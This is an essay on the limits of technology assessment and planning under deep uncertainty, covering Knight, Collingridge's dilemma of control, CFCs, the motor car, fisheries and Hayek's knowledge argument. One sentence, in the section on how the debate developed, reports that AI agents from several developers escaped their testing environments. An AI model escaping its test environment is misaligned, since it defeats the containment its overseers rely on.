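# Limits of planning and anticipatory assessment for powerful technologies under deep uncertainty

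## What it means to assess a technology before its effects are known

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's wider consequences, done to inform decisions about it. Governments, parliaments and research institutes carry it out, and they most want the results early, while they can still choose what to fund, permit or forbid. But there is least to study at that stage, because a new chemical, crop or computer system has few users and no long-term record. Many of its effects will also depend on what people later decide to do with it. Economists, philosophers and policy researchers have argued since the 1930s over how much anyone can know or control under such conditions, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has now revived the argument.

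Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, caused harm that nobody foresaw in time or could quickly undo. They were fairly inert, and less hazardous in ordinary use than the substances they replaced. Nobody had noticed that such gases might destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere until scientists proposed a mechanism in 1974, according to *Twelve late lessons* (2001), a study of slow responses to hazards by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. After that warning, Johnson & Johnson removed CFCs from its aerosols in 1977, eight years before the discovery of the ozone hole, as the agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013) records. But the gases already in the air stayed there, and the agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following half-century.

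### Foreseeing, steering and correcting

The CFC story involves three abilities that people often conflate when they discuss technology. Foreseeing means predicting a technology's effects and, if possible, how likely they are. Steering means influencing which version of a technology people build, who uses it and under what rules. Correcting means noticing that a choice was wrong and changing it before the damage grows large.

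It is understandable that people confuse prediction with control. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight listed "control of the future" and "increased power of prediction" as separate ways of dealing with uncertainty, but added that they are closely related because the main practical use of knowledge is control. Still, people can have either without the other. With asbestos, some people foresaw part of the harm but could not get anyone to act on it. Warnings and calls for studies of workers' deaths date from between 1898 and the 1920s, but the European Environment Agency notes that no systematic monitoring of workers' health followed, although the techniques existed.

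A government can steer technology without foreseeing its effects. If it cannot tell which of several reactor designs will disappoint, it can fund more than one. Stirling, a science policy researcher, argued for such diversity in *Keep it complex* (2010), noting that development often settles on one option and crowds out the rest, as with the QWERTY keyboard, VHS tape and the light-water reactor. Stirling concludes that the direction of technical progress is a matter of social choice. The examples show that alternatives existed, but not whether anyone at the time could have deliberately picked a better one.

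Correcting a mistaken assessment takes time, and someone has to be looking for the mistake. Knight remarked that learning is slow and that both the learner and the situation change while it goes on. Sometimes the delay is avoidable because the necessary experiments could have been ordered earlier. Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) as a new disease of cattle in 1986. British officials were reassured by the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989, and eventually found that they did. The sheep disease scrapie was then a favoured explanation of the outbreak, but experiments on whether it could infect cattle did not start until 1996.

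People can assess in advance how easy a mistake will be to correct, sometimes without knowing what the mistake will be. Chemists knew from the outset that CFCs were novel, long-lasting and quick to disperse. The European Environment Agency argues that this was enough to conclude that any problem they caused would take many years to go away. A rule against persistent chemicals also stops substances that would never have hurt anyone, but it does not depend on predicting the ozone hole.

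The distinction matters because an objection to planning usually applies to only one of these abilities. A poor forecasting record is evidence against foresight and against any policy that only works if the forecast is right. It is much weaker evidence against a policy designed to do tolerably well whatever happens. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research institute RAND, therefore asked which present actions will be consistent with long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, went further and argued that advice built on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Lempert helped to invent the alternative to prediction-based advice, and any claim that it leads to better decisions needs separate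 evidence.

### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Most of this literature starts from Knight's definitions of "risk" and "uncertainty". Risk is measurable, because we know how outcomes are distributed across similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. A fire insurer cannot predict which houses will burn this year but knows roughly how many will, so it can turn an unpredictable loss into a steady cost by insuring thousands of them.

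Uncertainty, in Knight's sense, arises when a situation is too nearly unique to be grouped with similar cases. People can name the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. The European Environment Agency gives the example of antibiotics in animal feed. From about 1965, experts thought it likely that the practice would breed resistance affecting people, but they could not say how probable the harm was.

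Knight granted that a person can always put a number on an uncertain outcome. Someone facing a single decision turns an opinion into odds and acts on them, and for that decision it makes no practical difference whether the odds rest on statistics or a hunch. Unlike statistical odds, though, a lone opinion gives no way to separate the quality of the judgement from luck, so nobody can check it. Knight's partial remedy was to group many decisions by the same person and look for regularity. Forecasting tournaments later developed roughly this idea into a systematic method.

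Ignorance means not knowing which outcomes are possible. Before 1974, a regulator could not have assigned even a low probability to the ozone hole, because nobody had identified it as a possibility. The European Environment Agency distinguishes institutional ignorance, where someone in society has the relevant knowledge but the decision-makers do not, from societal ignorance, where nobody has it. Better communication can cure institutional ignorance. For societal ignorance, the agency recommends research and the use of diverse, adaptable technologies that limit the harm from surprises.

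Deep uncertainty is the broadest of the four terms. In the definition by Lempert and colleagues, it exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- which models describe how the main forces shaping the future relate to each other
- which probability distributions to use for the important variables in those models
- how to value the possible outcomes

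This extends Knight's account by counting disagreement as well as lack of knowledge, and by including disagreement about values. In energy policy, for example, Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different ways of producing energy. Each study on its own appeared to be assessing risk in Knight's sense, and many gave a tiny margin of error or none. But their results differed by several orders of magnitude, and a minister could have found support in them for almost any ranking of the technologies.

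Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel's encyclopedia entry *Deep Uncertainty* (2013) puts these conditions on a scale of five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At level 1, the future is clear enough that analysts only vary their assumptions slightly. At level 2, they can attach probabilities to the alternatives, and at level 3 they can only rank them from more to less likely. At level 4, they can identify plausible futures but cannot rank them, or the parties dispute the ranking. At level 5, they know only that they do not know. Walker and colleagues warn that research can move a problem up the scale, because closer study of a complicated process may expose uncertainties that nobody had noticed.

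### Who assesses and who plans

The U.S. *Technology Assessment Act of 1972* gave technology assessment its classic mandate. It created an Office of Technology Assessment to provide "early indications" of the probable benefits and harms of technology. The office's duties included tracing cause and effect "where possible", comparing alternative methods and programmes, and identifying where more research was needed. The phrase "where possible" suggests that Congress did not assume the office could always foresee a technology's effects.

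Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, took up similar work in 2002. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) uses a working definition of technology assessment that covers an innovation's primary, secondary, indirect and delayed interactions with society, the environment and the economy. GAO's assessments may set out policy options but, unlike its ordinary audits, do not recommend one.

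In Europe, technology assessment mostly serves parliaments. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) lists 14 full members, including national bodies, the European Parliament and Catalonia. EPTA's *Organisational rules* (2019) allow the work to be done by a permanent parliamentary committee, a unit in the parliament's administration or an independent institute with a standing mandate to advise. Recent projects listed by EPTA include German studies of the spread of antibiotic resistance and of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

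A planner goes further than an assessor, who supplies information, and commits people and money to a set of coordinated actions meant to reach a goal. Ministries, armies, companies and, in some countries, central planning agencies all make plans. A plan usually contains an assessment, stated or implied, of what its actions will cause, so limits on assessment also limit planning. Long-range planning can still succeed. Lempert and colleagues count the West's Cold War policy of containment and the first American transcontinental railroads as impressive successes, achieved with experience, rules of thumb and "perhaps some luck".

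### How the debate developed

In the 1930s and 1940s, economists debated whether a central authority could run an economy as well as markets do. Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could gather the necessary knowledge, which is scattered among many people. The philosopher Karl Popper, writing during the Second World War, defended piecemeal reform against schemes to remake whole societies. Both were writing about economies and political systems, and later critics applied their arguments to technology.

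In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), the philosopher and historian of science Jerome Ravetz criticised industrialised science, meaning capital-intensive research organised around contracts, projects and sponsors' goals. Assessors depend on such research for their facts, so they inherit its faults. The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gave the difficulty its best-known form, the dilemma of control, in which a technology is easy to change at first but has become hard to change by the time its harms are known. During the 2010s British and EU research funders took up responsible innovation, a framework under which researchers consider consequences and consult outsiders during their work.

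By 2026 the dispute had moved to AI. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) wrote *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* after AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google had escaped their testing environments. They describe an evidence dilemma, in which governments either act on little evidence or wait for evidence that may come too late. They also cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

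### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Much of the case against planning rests on general premises, such as the claim that useful knowledge is scattered. Such arguments can show that a planner will never know everything, but not how much a planner needs to know for a particular job. Taken too far, they imply that some things people have already done are impossible.

Case histories supply detail that arguments lack, but the people who choose the cases usually know how they ended. For the first volume of its *Late lessons* series, the European Environment Agency looked back at a selection of hazards and asked whether earlier action could have prevented harm. Across both volumes, only five of 34 case studies describe precautionary action. A collection that starts from known hazards will be full of failures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often societies act in time. A casebook of disasters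 also can't be used to judge how far to trust a warning, because it would look the same even if there were ten equally confident warnings about harmless products for every sound one. The agency tried to meet this objection by including an analysis of 88 claimed false alarms in the second volume.

Successful warnings are hard to identify afterwards. If experts warn of a harm, a government acts, and the harm never arrives, the action may have worked or there may have been no danger. Such warnings are self-defeating in the sense that acting on them removes the evidence that they were right. Before the year 2000, for example, programmers repaired software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary. If one country bans a chemical and its neighbour does not, researchers can compare the two, but after a worldwide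 ban they have to rely on what they know about how the chemical acts. Hindsight makes past dangers look easier to spot than they were, and self-defeating warnings make successful prevention look rarer than it was, but nobody knows how large either error is.

Scored forecasts reduce hindsight bias because forecasters state probabilities beforehand, and someone later compares them with what happened. But this works only for questions with a clear answer by a set date, which favours short horizons and narrow events. Someone also has to think of the question, and a forecasting tournament held in 1970 would probably not have included one about the ozone layer. And if people act on a forecast, they may change the outcome, so a sound forecast can score badly, just as a heeded warning can look like a false alarm.

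The records of assessment offices show what they produced and who asked for it, but the influence of that work is much harder to trace. Under the 1972 Act, assessments were to be "one factor" in Congress's deliberations, and a legislator who votes in line with a report might have voted the same way without it.

Decision models let analysts test a policy against many imagined futures, from hundreds to millions in the method of Lempert and colleagues. Ideally the set is wide enough that at least one future will roughly match what happens. Nobody can check this beforehand, and a model built around the wrong mechanism can produce a million futures without including one close to what happens.

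Researchers can also examine AI directly, through tests before release and reports of incidents afterwards. This is the most immediate evidence available, but it goes out of date quickly as developers replace their models. Test results before release differ from how systems behave or are used afterwards, a problem known as the evaluation gap. Régis and colleagues also caution that we may know an AI system can help with certain cyberattacks and still be unable to estimate how many more attacks will occur or how much more severe they will be.

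## Collingridge's argument that control comes too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that societies must meet two conditions to avoid a technology's harms. They must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it in a way that avoids those effects. He argued that societies seldom meet both conditions at once.

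While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its social consequences "to warrant controlling its development". Somebody may guess the harm correctly, but a government that hears many guesses has no good reason to act on that one. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge concluded that controlling a technology is difficult and quite often impossible.

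The philosopher Marvin Croy turned this into a formal argument. As Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs it, the steps are roughly these:

- People who want to control a technology either predict its consequences early or react to them as they unfold.
- Early prediction fails because it is unreliable.
- Late reaction fails because the technology has become rigid.
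- So the attempt at control fails either way.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Collingridge rejected the premise about rigidity, at least as a universal rule. He thought technologies become rigid largely because of how people design and organise them, and most of his advice is about avoiding rigidity.

The dilemma is easy to confuse with the "pacing problem", in which technology changes exponentially while law and society change incrementally. Thierer (2018) discusses the two together in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*. Faster lawmaking would help with the pacing problem, but it would not help a legislature that does not know what to legislate against.

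### The motor car and how entrenchment works

Collingridge's main illustration was the motor car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed its design or the rules for its use, but they could not have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the demand for a non-renewable fuel or the effects on social life. According to Hansard (1908), the record of debates in the British Parliament, a speaker in the House of Lords that July described the "dust nuisance" that motor traffic inflicted on cottagers, especially on Sunday afternoons, their only holiday. A Royal Commission had already suggested altering the cars, treating the roads or regulating speed. So legislators had practical ideas for reducing one of the car's harms, but it was a different harm from the ones that troubled people seventy years later.

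By 1980 anyone could list the car's problems, but changing the car meant changing much else. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies adjust to a successful one until it is hard to alter any of them alone. Refineries produce fuel for the car's engine, garages stock its parts, and builders put houses and shops at distances that suit drivers. Each adjustment makes sense to whoever makes it. But a government that wants a different engine then has to deal with the refineries and garages too, and one that wants fewer cars has to deal with people who live ten miles from their work.

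Entrenchment is also political. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, describes how constituencies build up around a technology and acquire an interest in keeping it. They may fight a change even if it is technically simple. Buying off opponents solves only the political problem, so a change that depends on new infrastructure may still take decades even when everybody wants it.

Collingridge rejected fatalism about controlling technology, arguing that if some technologies become more deeply entrenched than others, people can take that into account when they choose between them. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track and note that pessimism about control may support technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people want.

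### Why he did not recommend better prediction

Collingridge thought that most attempts to escape the dilemma tried to improve early prediction, and he had Bayesian decision theory particularly in mind. A planner who uses it lists the possible outcomes of each option, assigns each outcome a probability and a value, multiplies the two, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total. That total can be wrong if the list omits an outcome. If a planner in 1908 had left out smog because nobody had thought of it, estimating the probability of dust more carefully would not have corrected the total. Collingridge therefore said that people choose between new technologies under ignorance and cannot maximise expected gain.

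He also had a philosophical reason, which he took from Karl Popper. On this view, people can never prove a decision right and can only expose it to criticism and drop it if it fails. Collingridge called the opposite view "justificationist", meaning that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that justificationism in practice pressures decision-makers to hide uncertainty. An official who has to show that a choice is correct has little reason to dwell on what could make it wrong.

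Croy objects that Collingridge used the word "ignorance" for two different conditions. In the theoretical passages it means that nobody can list every possible state of the world, a permanent limit that affects every decision. In discussions of actual technologies it means that nobody can predict the effects well enough to justify control, a problem of degree that research can reduce. Croy's example is the electric car, whose consequences people could forecast much better in 1990 than anyone could forecast those of the petrol car in 1908. The objection seems right, and it means that the case against prediction has to be made separately for each technology.

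Some people still advocate prediction. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) offers two ways out of the dilemma. The first is to keep regulation agile, which is close to Collingridge's own advice. The second is to predict, as early as possible, the futures a technology might bring and the regulations that people living in them would accept. Collingridge would have regarded the second as a return to the approach that had already failed.

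### Deciding under ignorance

Collingridge proposed that planners who cannot choose a technology by its consequences look instead at the technology itself. He imagined a controller who steers a system through an environment by adjusting its settings. Each adjustment takes time to work, and the rewards depend on an environment that nobody can predict. But the controller can find out beforehand how quickly and cheaply the system responds.

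Collingridge gave this advice in several forms, three of which he treated as equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. The main terms are these:

- **Corrigibility.** A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage that they cannot soon put right.
- **Controllability.** A system is controllable if its operators can respond to errors quickly and lose little performance in the meantime. Genus and Stirling apply the term more broadly, to how well and how promptly society can redirect a whole line of technology.
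- **Flexibility.** A plan is flexible if it keeps a range of technical options available, so that nobody has to rely on one.
- **Insensitivity to error.** A technology is insensitive to error if people can find and remedy a wrong choice soon, and if that choice costs little more than the right one would have. Later analysts call this extra cost regret.

These definitions depend on both how long people take to find a mistake and how long they then take to fix it. If a power station takes ten years to build, its owner must wait that long to find out whether anyone needed it, and may order three more in the meantime.

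Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy once a decision has turned out to be wrong, so a decision that is easy to control has a low control cost. But in a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge also wrote that people usually pay for high controllability with "high control costs", which here seems to mean what they spend in advance to make correction possible. The term is clearer if kept for the cost of the remedy. Collingridge advised planners who cannot estimate that cost to prefer options with low fixed costs, because they will lose less if they have to abandon the project.

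Planners can get the knowledge that this advice requires by studying earlier decisions about similar technologies and learning which features made mistakes expensive.

### What flexibility costs

Many small units give planners more room to change course than a few large ones, but they lose economies of scale. Collingridge accepted that flexibility is generally expensive. Suppose a utility expects demand to grow by 1,000 megawatts over ten years. It can order one large station now at £1 million per megawatt, or add 100-megawatt stations as demand grows, at £1.2 million per megawatt. If demand grows by only 300 megawatts, the utility can stop after building about four small stations.

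| Growth in demand | One large station | Small stations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts, as forecast | £1,000 million | £1,200 million |
| 300 megawatts | £1,000 million | £480 million |

A Bayesian planner would ask how likely each row is. If these are the only two futures, the small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of high growth is below about 72%. A planner following Collingridge would instead compare the cost of each mistake. Wrongly choosing small stations costs an extra £200 million, and wrongly choosing the large one costs an extra £520 million, so the small stations are the safer choice even if nobody agrees on the odds.

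### Four obstacles

Collingridge thought that several forces push societies towards inflexible technologies even when better ones are available. In energy policy he described a "hedging circle", which works as follows:

1. Forecasters make generous assumptions about growth in the economy and in energy demand, just in case.
2. Planners regard a shortage as the expensive mistake, so they build enough capacity to meet the generous forecast.
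3. The existing system offers little variety, and they build more of the same large stations.
4. Consumers get used to plentiful energy and use more of it.
5. Demand rises towards the forecast, which then looks like a good forecast, and planners use the same method again.

Within the circle, expanding the existing system always seems less risky than investing in small-scale supply or energy efficiency. Genus and Stirling call this a fallacy. The forecast may well come true, but partly because of the building programme, so its accuracy is not evidence that people would have suffered without the new stations.

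Competition between firms or countries is another obstacle, although it sometimes produces more alternatives. Collingridge noticed that when everyone has come to see a particular technology as the future, rivals compete to build the best version of it. Each is then reluctant to look for something else or to listen to criticism of that technology.

Experts are often best placed to notice a mistake, but Collingridge did not trust them to do it. He thought they tended to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical, and that they served the large organisations and governments that commissioned their work. Administrative arrangements make this worse. Some interests can afford more expertise than others, secrecy rules keep important facts from critics, and a few people can dominate a field, as Collingridge thought the leading authority on environmental lead did in the 1930s, when his findings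 set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and did not look to neutral experts as a remedy. He saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates, though Genus and Stirling add that this holds only while they keep to scientific norms.

Scale is the obstacle that is easiest to measure. Collingridge applied four indicators of it to system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle:

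- With a long lead time, years pass before anyone can learn from the finished product.
- With a large unit size, each mistake is big and there are few units to learn from.
- In a capital-intensive project, most of the money is gone before the mistake comes to light.
- If a technology depends on specialised infrastructure, the owners can rarely put that infrastructure to another use.

People usually choose these features because they may save money if the decision is right. If it is wrong, they slow the response and raise the cost of the remedy. Collingridge's cases support this, but he chose them himself and they are all failures, so they may not be representative.

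### How little people know at the start

Liebert and Schmidt identify three assumptions in the dilemma, about time, what people know, and who has the power to act. They complain that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, which makes the argument hard to test. If "early" just means "before we know the effects", then the claim that nobody knows the effects early is true by definition.

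They mainly challenge the assumption about knowledge. They argue that much of today's research, including research once called basic, is "technoscience", meaning that practical purposes drive it from the beginning. Assessors can therefore examine those purposes, and what the research might make possible, while funders are still setting the agenda. That is early enough to change things, and it does not require a forecast. This approach works well when the harm follows from a technology's purpose, as with a weapon. It helps much less with CFCs. Their makers wanted safer refrigerators, and examining that purpose would not have revealed the danger to the ozone layer.

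Parson makes a different objection, which is stronger for environmental risks. A new technology may cause harm through familiar mechanisms. A new kind of factory still burns fuel and emits pollutants, and chemists can often work out where those pollutants will go without fully understanding the factory. Parson says most of the major successes in environmental, health and safety regulation over the previous forty years were of this kind. Regulators could know that a product's emissions would be harmful without foreseeing its whole future.

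The information half of the dilemma is more convincing where this shortcut is unavailable. Parson lists three such cases: newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond to an innovation, and technologies whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined. The destruction of ozone by CFCs is an example of the first. With the car, the shortcut was available for only some of the effects. Chemists might have studied its exhaust in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the modern suburb by studying its engine.

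### How hard it is to act late

The motor car also shows that late control can work. Rich countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Parson finds this pattern in many other areas. Advocates of regulation often lose the first one or two disputes, but as an industry grows, so does the evidence that its pollution matters. Years of argument about whether a control is feasible also encourage engineers to develop one. Growth therefore strengthens the case for control even as it entrenches the technology. Parson even counts civil nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest example of the dilemma, among the successes.

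There are two reasons not to make too much of this. Cleaner exhausts left people's dependence on driving largely intact, so governments had changed one of the car's less entrenched parts. And Parson acknowledges that catching up would not count as a success if the environment collapsed suddenly or could not recover.

Fisheries often collapse. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters (1993), in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation*, tried to explain why people consistently take too much from a resource even when laws and scientists are supposed to stop them. Part of their explanation is a ratchet. Nothing limits investment during a run of good years, so fishing companies buy more boats and build more processing plants. When catches return to normal, the companies have debts and employees, which creates strong pressure to keep the boats, and they ask the government for help. The government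 pays a subsidy that it may intend to be temporary, and the extra boats keep fishing.

Scientists struggle to determine how many fish it is safe to catch, because fish populations vary naturally and early overfishing looks much like an ordinary bad year. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on an ocean, and even a modest test means catching fewer fish now with no guarantee of catching more later. Several interpretations of the evidence therefore remain respectable, and the industry promotes the one that allows more fishing. Scientists at the California Division of Fish and Game warned early on that the sardine catch could not grow without limit, and recommended an annual quota. The industry found other scientists who said it was virtually impossible to overfish an open-sea species. The sardine fishery collapsed, and the industry turned to the Peruvian anchoveta, whose catch fell from 10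 million tonnes to nearly nothing in a few years. Ludwig and colleagues report that researchers still did not agree how much of this decline was due to fishing and how much to El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific.

In Parson's reading, political pressure leads people to resolve uncertainty too optimistically, which is a separate mechanism from Collingridge's. It makes the dilemma worse in one respect, because Collingridge assumed that people eventually recognize the harm, only too late. In the anchoveta case, people did not agree on the cause even after a collapse, so they still lacked the knowledge that Collingridge expected them to gain late. The prospect of wealth, as in a gold rush, is also enough to make a powerful industry resist control before entrenchment.

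Fisheries also pose a problem for Collingridge's remedy. Ludwig and colleagues argue that people can find the sustainable catch only by trial and error, which requires exceeding it. They may not notice the overfishing until the damage is severe and often irreversible. A fleet of small, cheap boats would score well on all of Collingridge's indicators of scale and could still destroy a fish stock. Planners therefore have to consider both how easily they can sell the boats and how quickly the fish can recover.

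Ludwig and colleagues overstate their case in saying that people "inevitably" overexploit resources. They themselves mention Pacific salmon, where managers had let more fish spawn over the previous thirty years and Alaska had record catches, although ocean conditions seem to have helped. Their practical advice is more modest, and much of it resembles Collingridge's. They recommend acting before scientists reach a consensus, trying several strategies, monitoring the results and favouring reversible actions. Costanza (1993), in *Developing Ecological Research That Is Relevant for Achieving Sustainability*, agreed "wholeheartedly" with their general principles, but this agreement is not evidence that managers who follow the advice do better.

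### How much flexibility to buy

Croy's most serious objection is that planners may be unable to judge whether Collingridge's advice is worth the money. Collingridge tells them to choose the corrigible option, and admits that it costs more. To decide whether to spend the extra, they need to know roughly what monitoring will cost, how much damage mistakes will do and how long corrections will take. But if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy finds it ironic that Collingridge's advice is most needed in the early days of a technology, when these things are hardest to measure.

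The power station example has the same weakness. The small stations looked like the safer choice because the table included a future in which demand grew by only 300 megawatts. If the lowest plausible growth had been 900 megawatts, the utility would have needed at least nine small stations, at £1,080 million, and the large station would have been cheaper in both rows. The choice therefore depended on a judgment of how wrong the forecast could be, which is a kind of prediction.

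Collingridge answers that planners can judge flexibility from the system alone. This is reasonable when the question is which option is more flexible. Engineers know before they start that one design takes ten years to build and another takes two, and chemists knew that CFCs would persist. His answer does not settle how much anyone should give up for the more flexible option. Mistakes will certainly happen, as Croy says, but they may be trivial or rare. When a goal is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, accepting some rigidity in exchange for speed may be sensible.

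Croy also doubts that keeping options open means very much. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number available is always practically infinite. People want more useful options, and they need some foresight to tell which those are. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but perhaps a weaker one of the policy. Nobody has to count options to see that a city that can still run either trams or buses has a kind of freedom that a city with only a motorway lacks.

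Liebert and Schmidt raise a related worry that people who took Collingridge's criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether. Croy's alternative avoids this. People usually have some ability to predict, but not enough, and Croy would match the strategy to how much they have. When they know very little, they should pursue a varied set of designs and make sure that some are corrigible. As they learn more, they can put more money into the designs that look best. This weaker rule gives up Collingridge's claim to do without prediction, but it is easier to defend, and a government could follow it without paying for flexibility everywhere.

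### Who does the controlling

Some critics accused Collingridge of treating technology and society as separate, with society trying to steer technology from outside. Genus and Stirling trace this criticism to Johnston in 1984 and Kiran in 2012. Liebert and Schmidt similarly compare this outlook to that of an engineer studying a machine tool from the outside. The criticism matters because researchers, firms and users shape a technology throughout its development, so there may be many chances to intervene between "too early" and "too late". Kiran favours working across disciplines midway through the process, while the participants are still deciding what the technology is for.

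Collingridge replied to Johnston in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find the reply somewhat defensive, but Collingridge's account of the obstacles supports it. In that account, the hedging circle involves forecasters and consumers as much as power stations, and dogmatism is a fault of institutions. Johnston's criticism applies better to the dilemma as people usually quote it than to the rest of Collingridge's work.

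In *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann objects to any attempt to solve the dilemma. Nordmann argues that anyone who looks for a solution already treats the future as something people can design, and that technology assessors who claim to have found one share the conceit of the technologists they assess. This objection has some force against attempts at early prediction, but less against Collingridge, who assumed that people would get the future wrong and wanted them to be able to recover.

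Genus and Stirling examined the literature on responsible innovation and found that writers often invoke Collingridge's dilemma but seldom discuss his remedies in any depth. They base this on a critical reading and do not give a count. Writers who do mention the remedies tend to reduce them to watching for errors and keeping technologies corrigible, leaving out his points about competition, expert dogmatism and scale. One exception is *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, which notes that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable.

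People who adopt flexibility as a goal may still achieve little of it. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) observes that in practice flexibility often means only periodic evaluation. A committee can review a technology every two years and still be unable to change it. Collingridge wanted to spread the power to make changes among groups with different interests, each with a veto, but he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology or how to give weak groups real influence over strong ones. Genus and Stirling consider this the largest gap in his work and say that later writers have not filled it.

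Genus and Stirling also see a conflict between Collingridge's advice and problems that need large and rapid changes. Collingridge followed the political scientist Charles Lindblom in favouring small steps, and said that people should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. Climate change makes this rule hard to follow. Replacing an energy system quickly means building many things that are large, expensive and slow to reverse, while keeping the old system means staying with one of the most entrenched technologies there is. Genus and Stirling suggest that small steps can occasionally add up to a transformation, but they admit that the tension remains.

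## Arguments against comprehensive planning

Collingridge's preference for small, reversible steps came from an older dispute about planning, especially from the work of Karl Popper and Charles Lindblom. They opposed comprehensive planning, in which an authority settles its goals, surveys every important alternative and consequence, and then directs many people's work according to one design. Friedrich Hayek thought such a planner would lack facts that other people already had. Popper thought the planner would also need knowledge that nobody had yet, and later writers on public policy doubted that officials could settle the goals at all.

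### Knowledge that never reaches the planner

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that everyone plans, so the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should plan separately. He granted that if a single planner knew all the available resources, techniques and preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. The planner would make the rate at which one good can replace another the same in every use. If one factory could replace a tonne of tin with two tonnes of aluminium and another would need five, moving a tonne of tin from the first to the second would save three tonnes of aluminium. The planner could keep making such transfers until the two rates were equal.

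Hayek objected that nobody has all the information a comprehensive plan requires. Each person knows a little about particular circumstances, and much of that knowledge is useful only for a short time. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone else knows of an idle machine or a surplus stock that could fill a gap in supplies. Statisticians have to leave out such details when they count slightly different things as one resource, so a central board that works from statistics never receives them.

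Hayek did not use the word "tacit" in 1945, though later writers often apply it to the knowledge he described. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but cannot fully explain, but one of Hayek's examples, the existence of a surplus stock, is easy to describe. The idea belongs more to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who in *The Republic of Science* (1962) compared scientific method to a craft that apprentices learn from a master. The difference matters because a planner could learn of a surplus stock through faster reporting, but could not acquire a skill that way.

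People on the spot still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices gave them enough information. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises. Users then economise or switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes, and so on. Tens of thousands of people move in the right direction, though hardly any of them know what made tin scarcer.

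If Hayek was right, a central authority cannot run everyday production as well as people who know their own circumstances and can see prices. His argument doesn't rule out a government assessing a chemical, because he accepted that a well-chosen body of experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge. Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021) goes further and demands that advocates of even a handful of tariffs and subsidies explain how officials would acquire the local knowledge they need. That question is fair for a subsidy meant to make an economy more productive, but a regulator who bans CFCs needs to know about the ozone layer and can leave each manufacturer to look for a substitute.

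Prices would not have revealed the danger either. Before 1974, nobody who bought a spray can paid for the damage to the ozone layer, so the price contained no information about it. Hayek explained how people adapt to a change once it affects what they buy and sell, but he did not show that people in a market can foresee the harms of a new technology.

### Whether computers weaken Hayek's argument

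Oskar Lange, an economist who had defended socialist planning in the 1930s, wrote in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that a computer could solve the economy's equations in less than a second. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell made a more detailed case in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). In its simplest form, the calculation is:

x = Ax + d

Here d is the quantity of each good meant for consumers, x is the total output of each good, and A is a table of how much of each good goes into one unit of every other. Most products have few direct inputs, so most entries in the table are zero. A computer can therefore start from a rough guess and improve it repeatedly, even for millions of products.

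Hayekians answer that a faster computer does not supply A or d. Hayek had already made this point in reply to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that consumers, in valuing finished goods, automatically valued the means of producing them. Hayek replied that this follows only for a mind that already knows all the conditions of supply, and that to assume such a mind is "to assume the problem away". He also observed that managers with the same equipment can produce at very different costs, and that keeping costs down takes constant effort, so the entries in A are not fixed engineering facts. A manager may not know how little tin a factory needs until tin becomes expensive, and a manager who reports to a planner has a reason to ask for too much.

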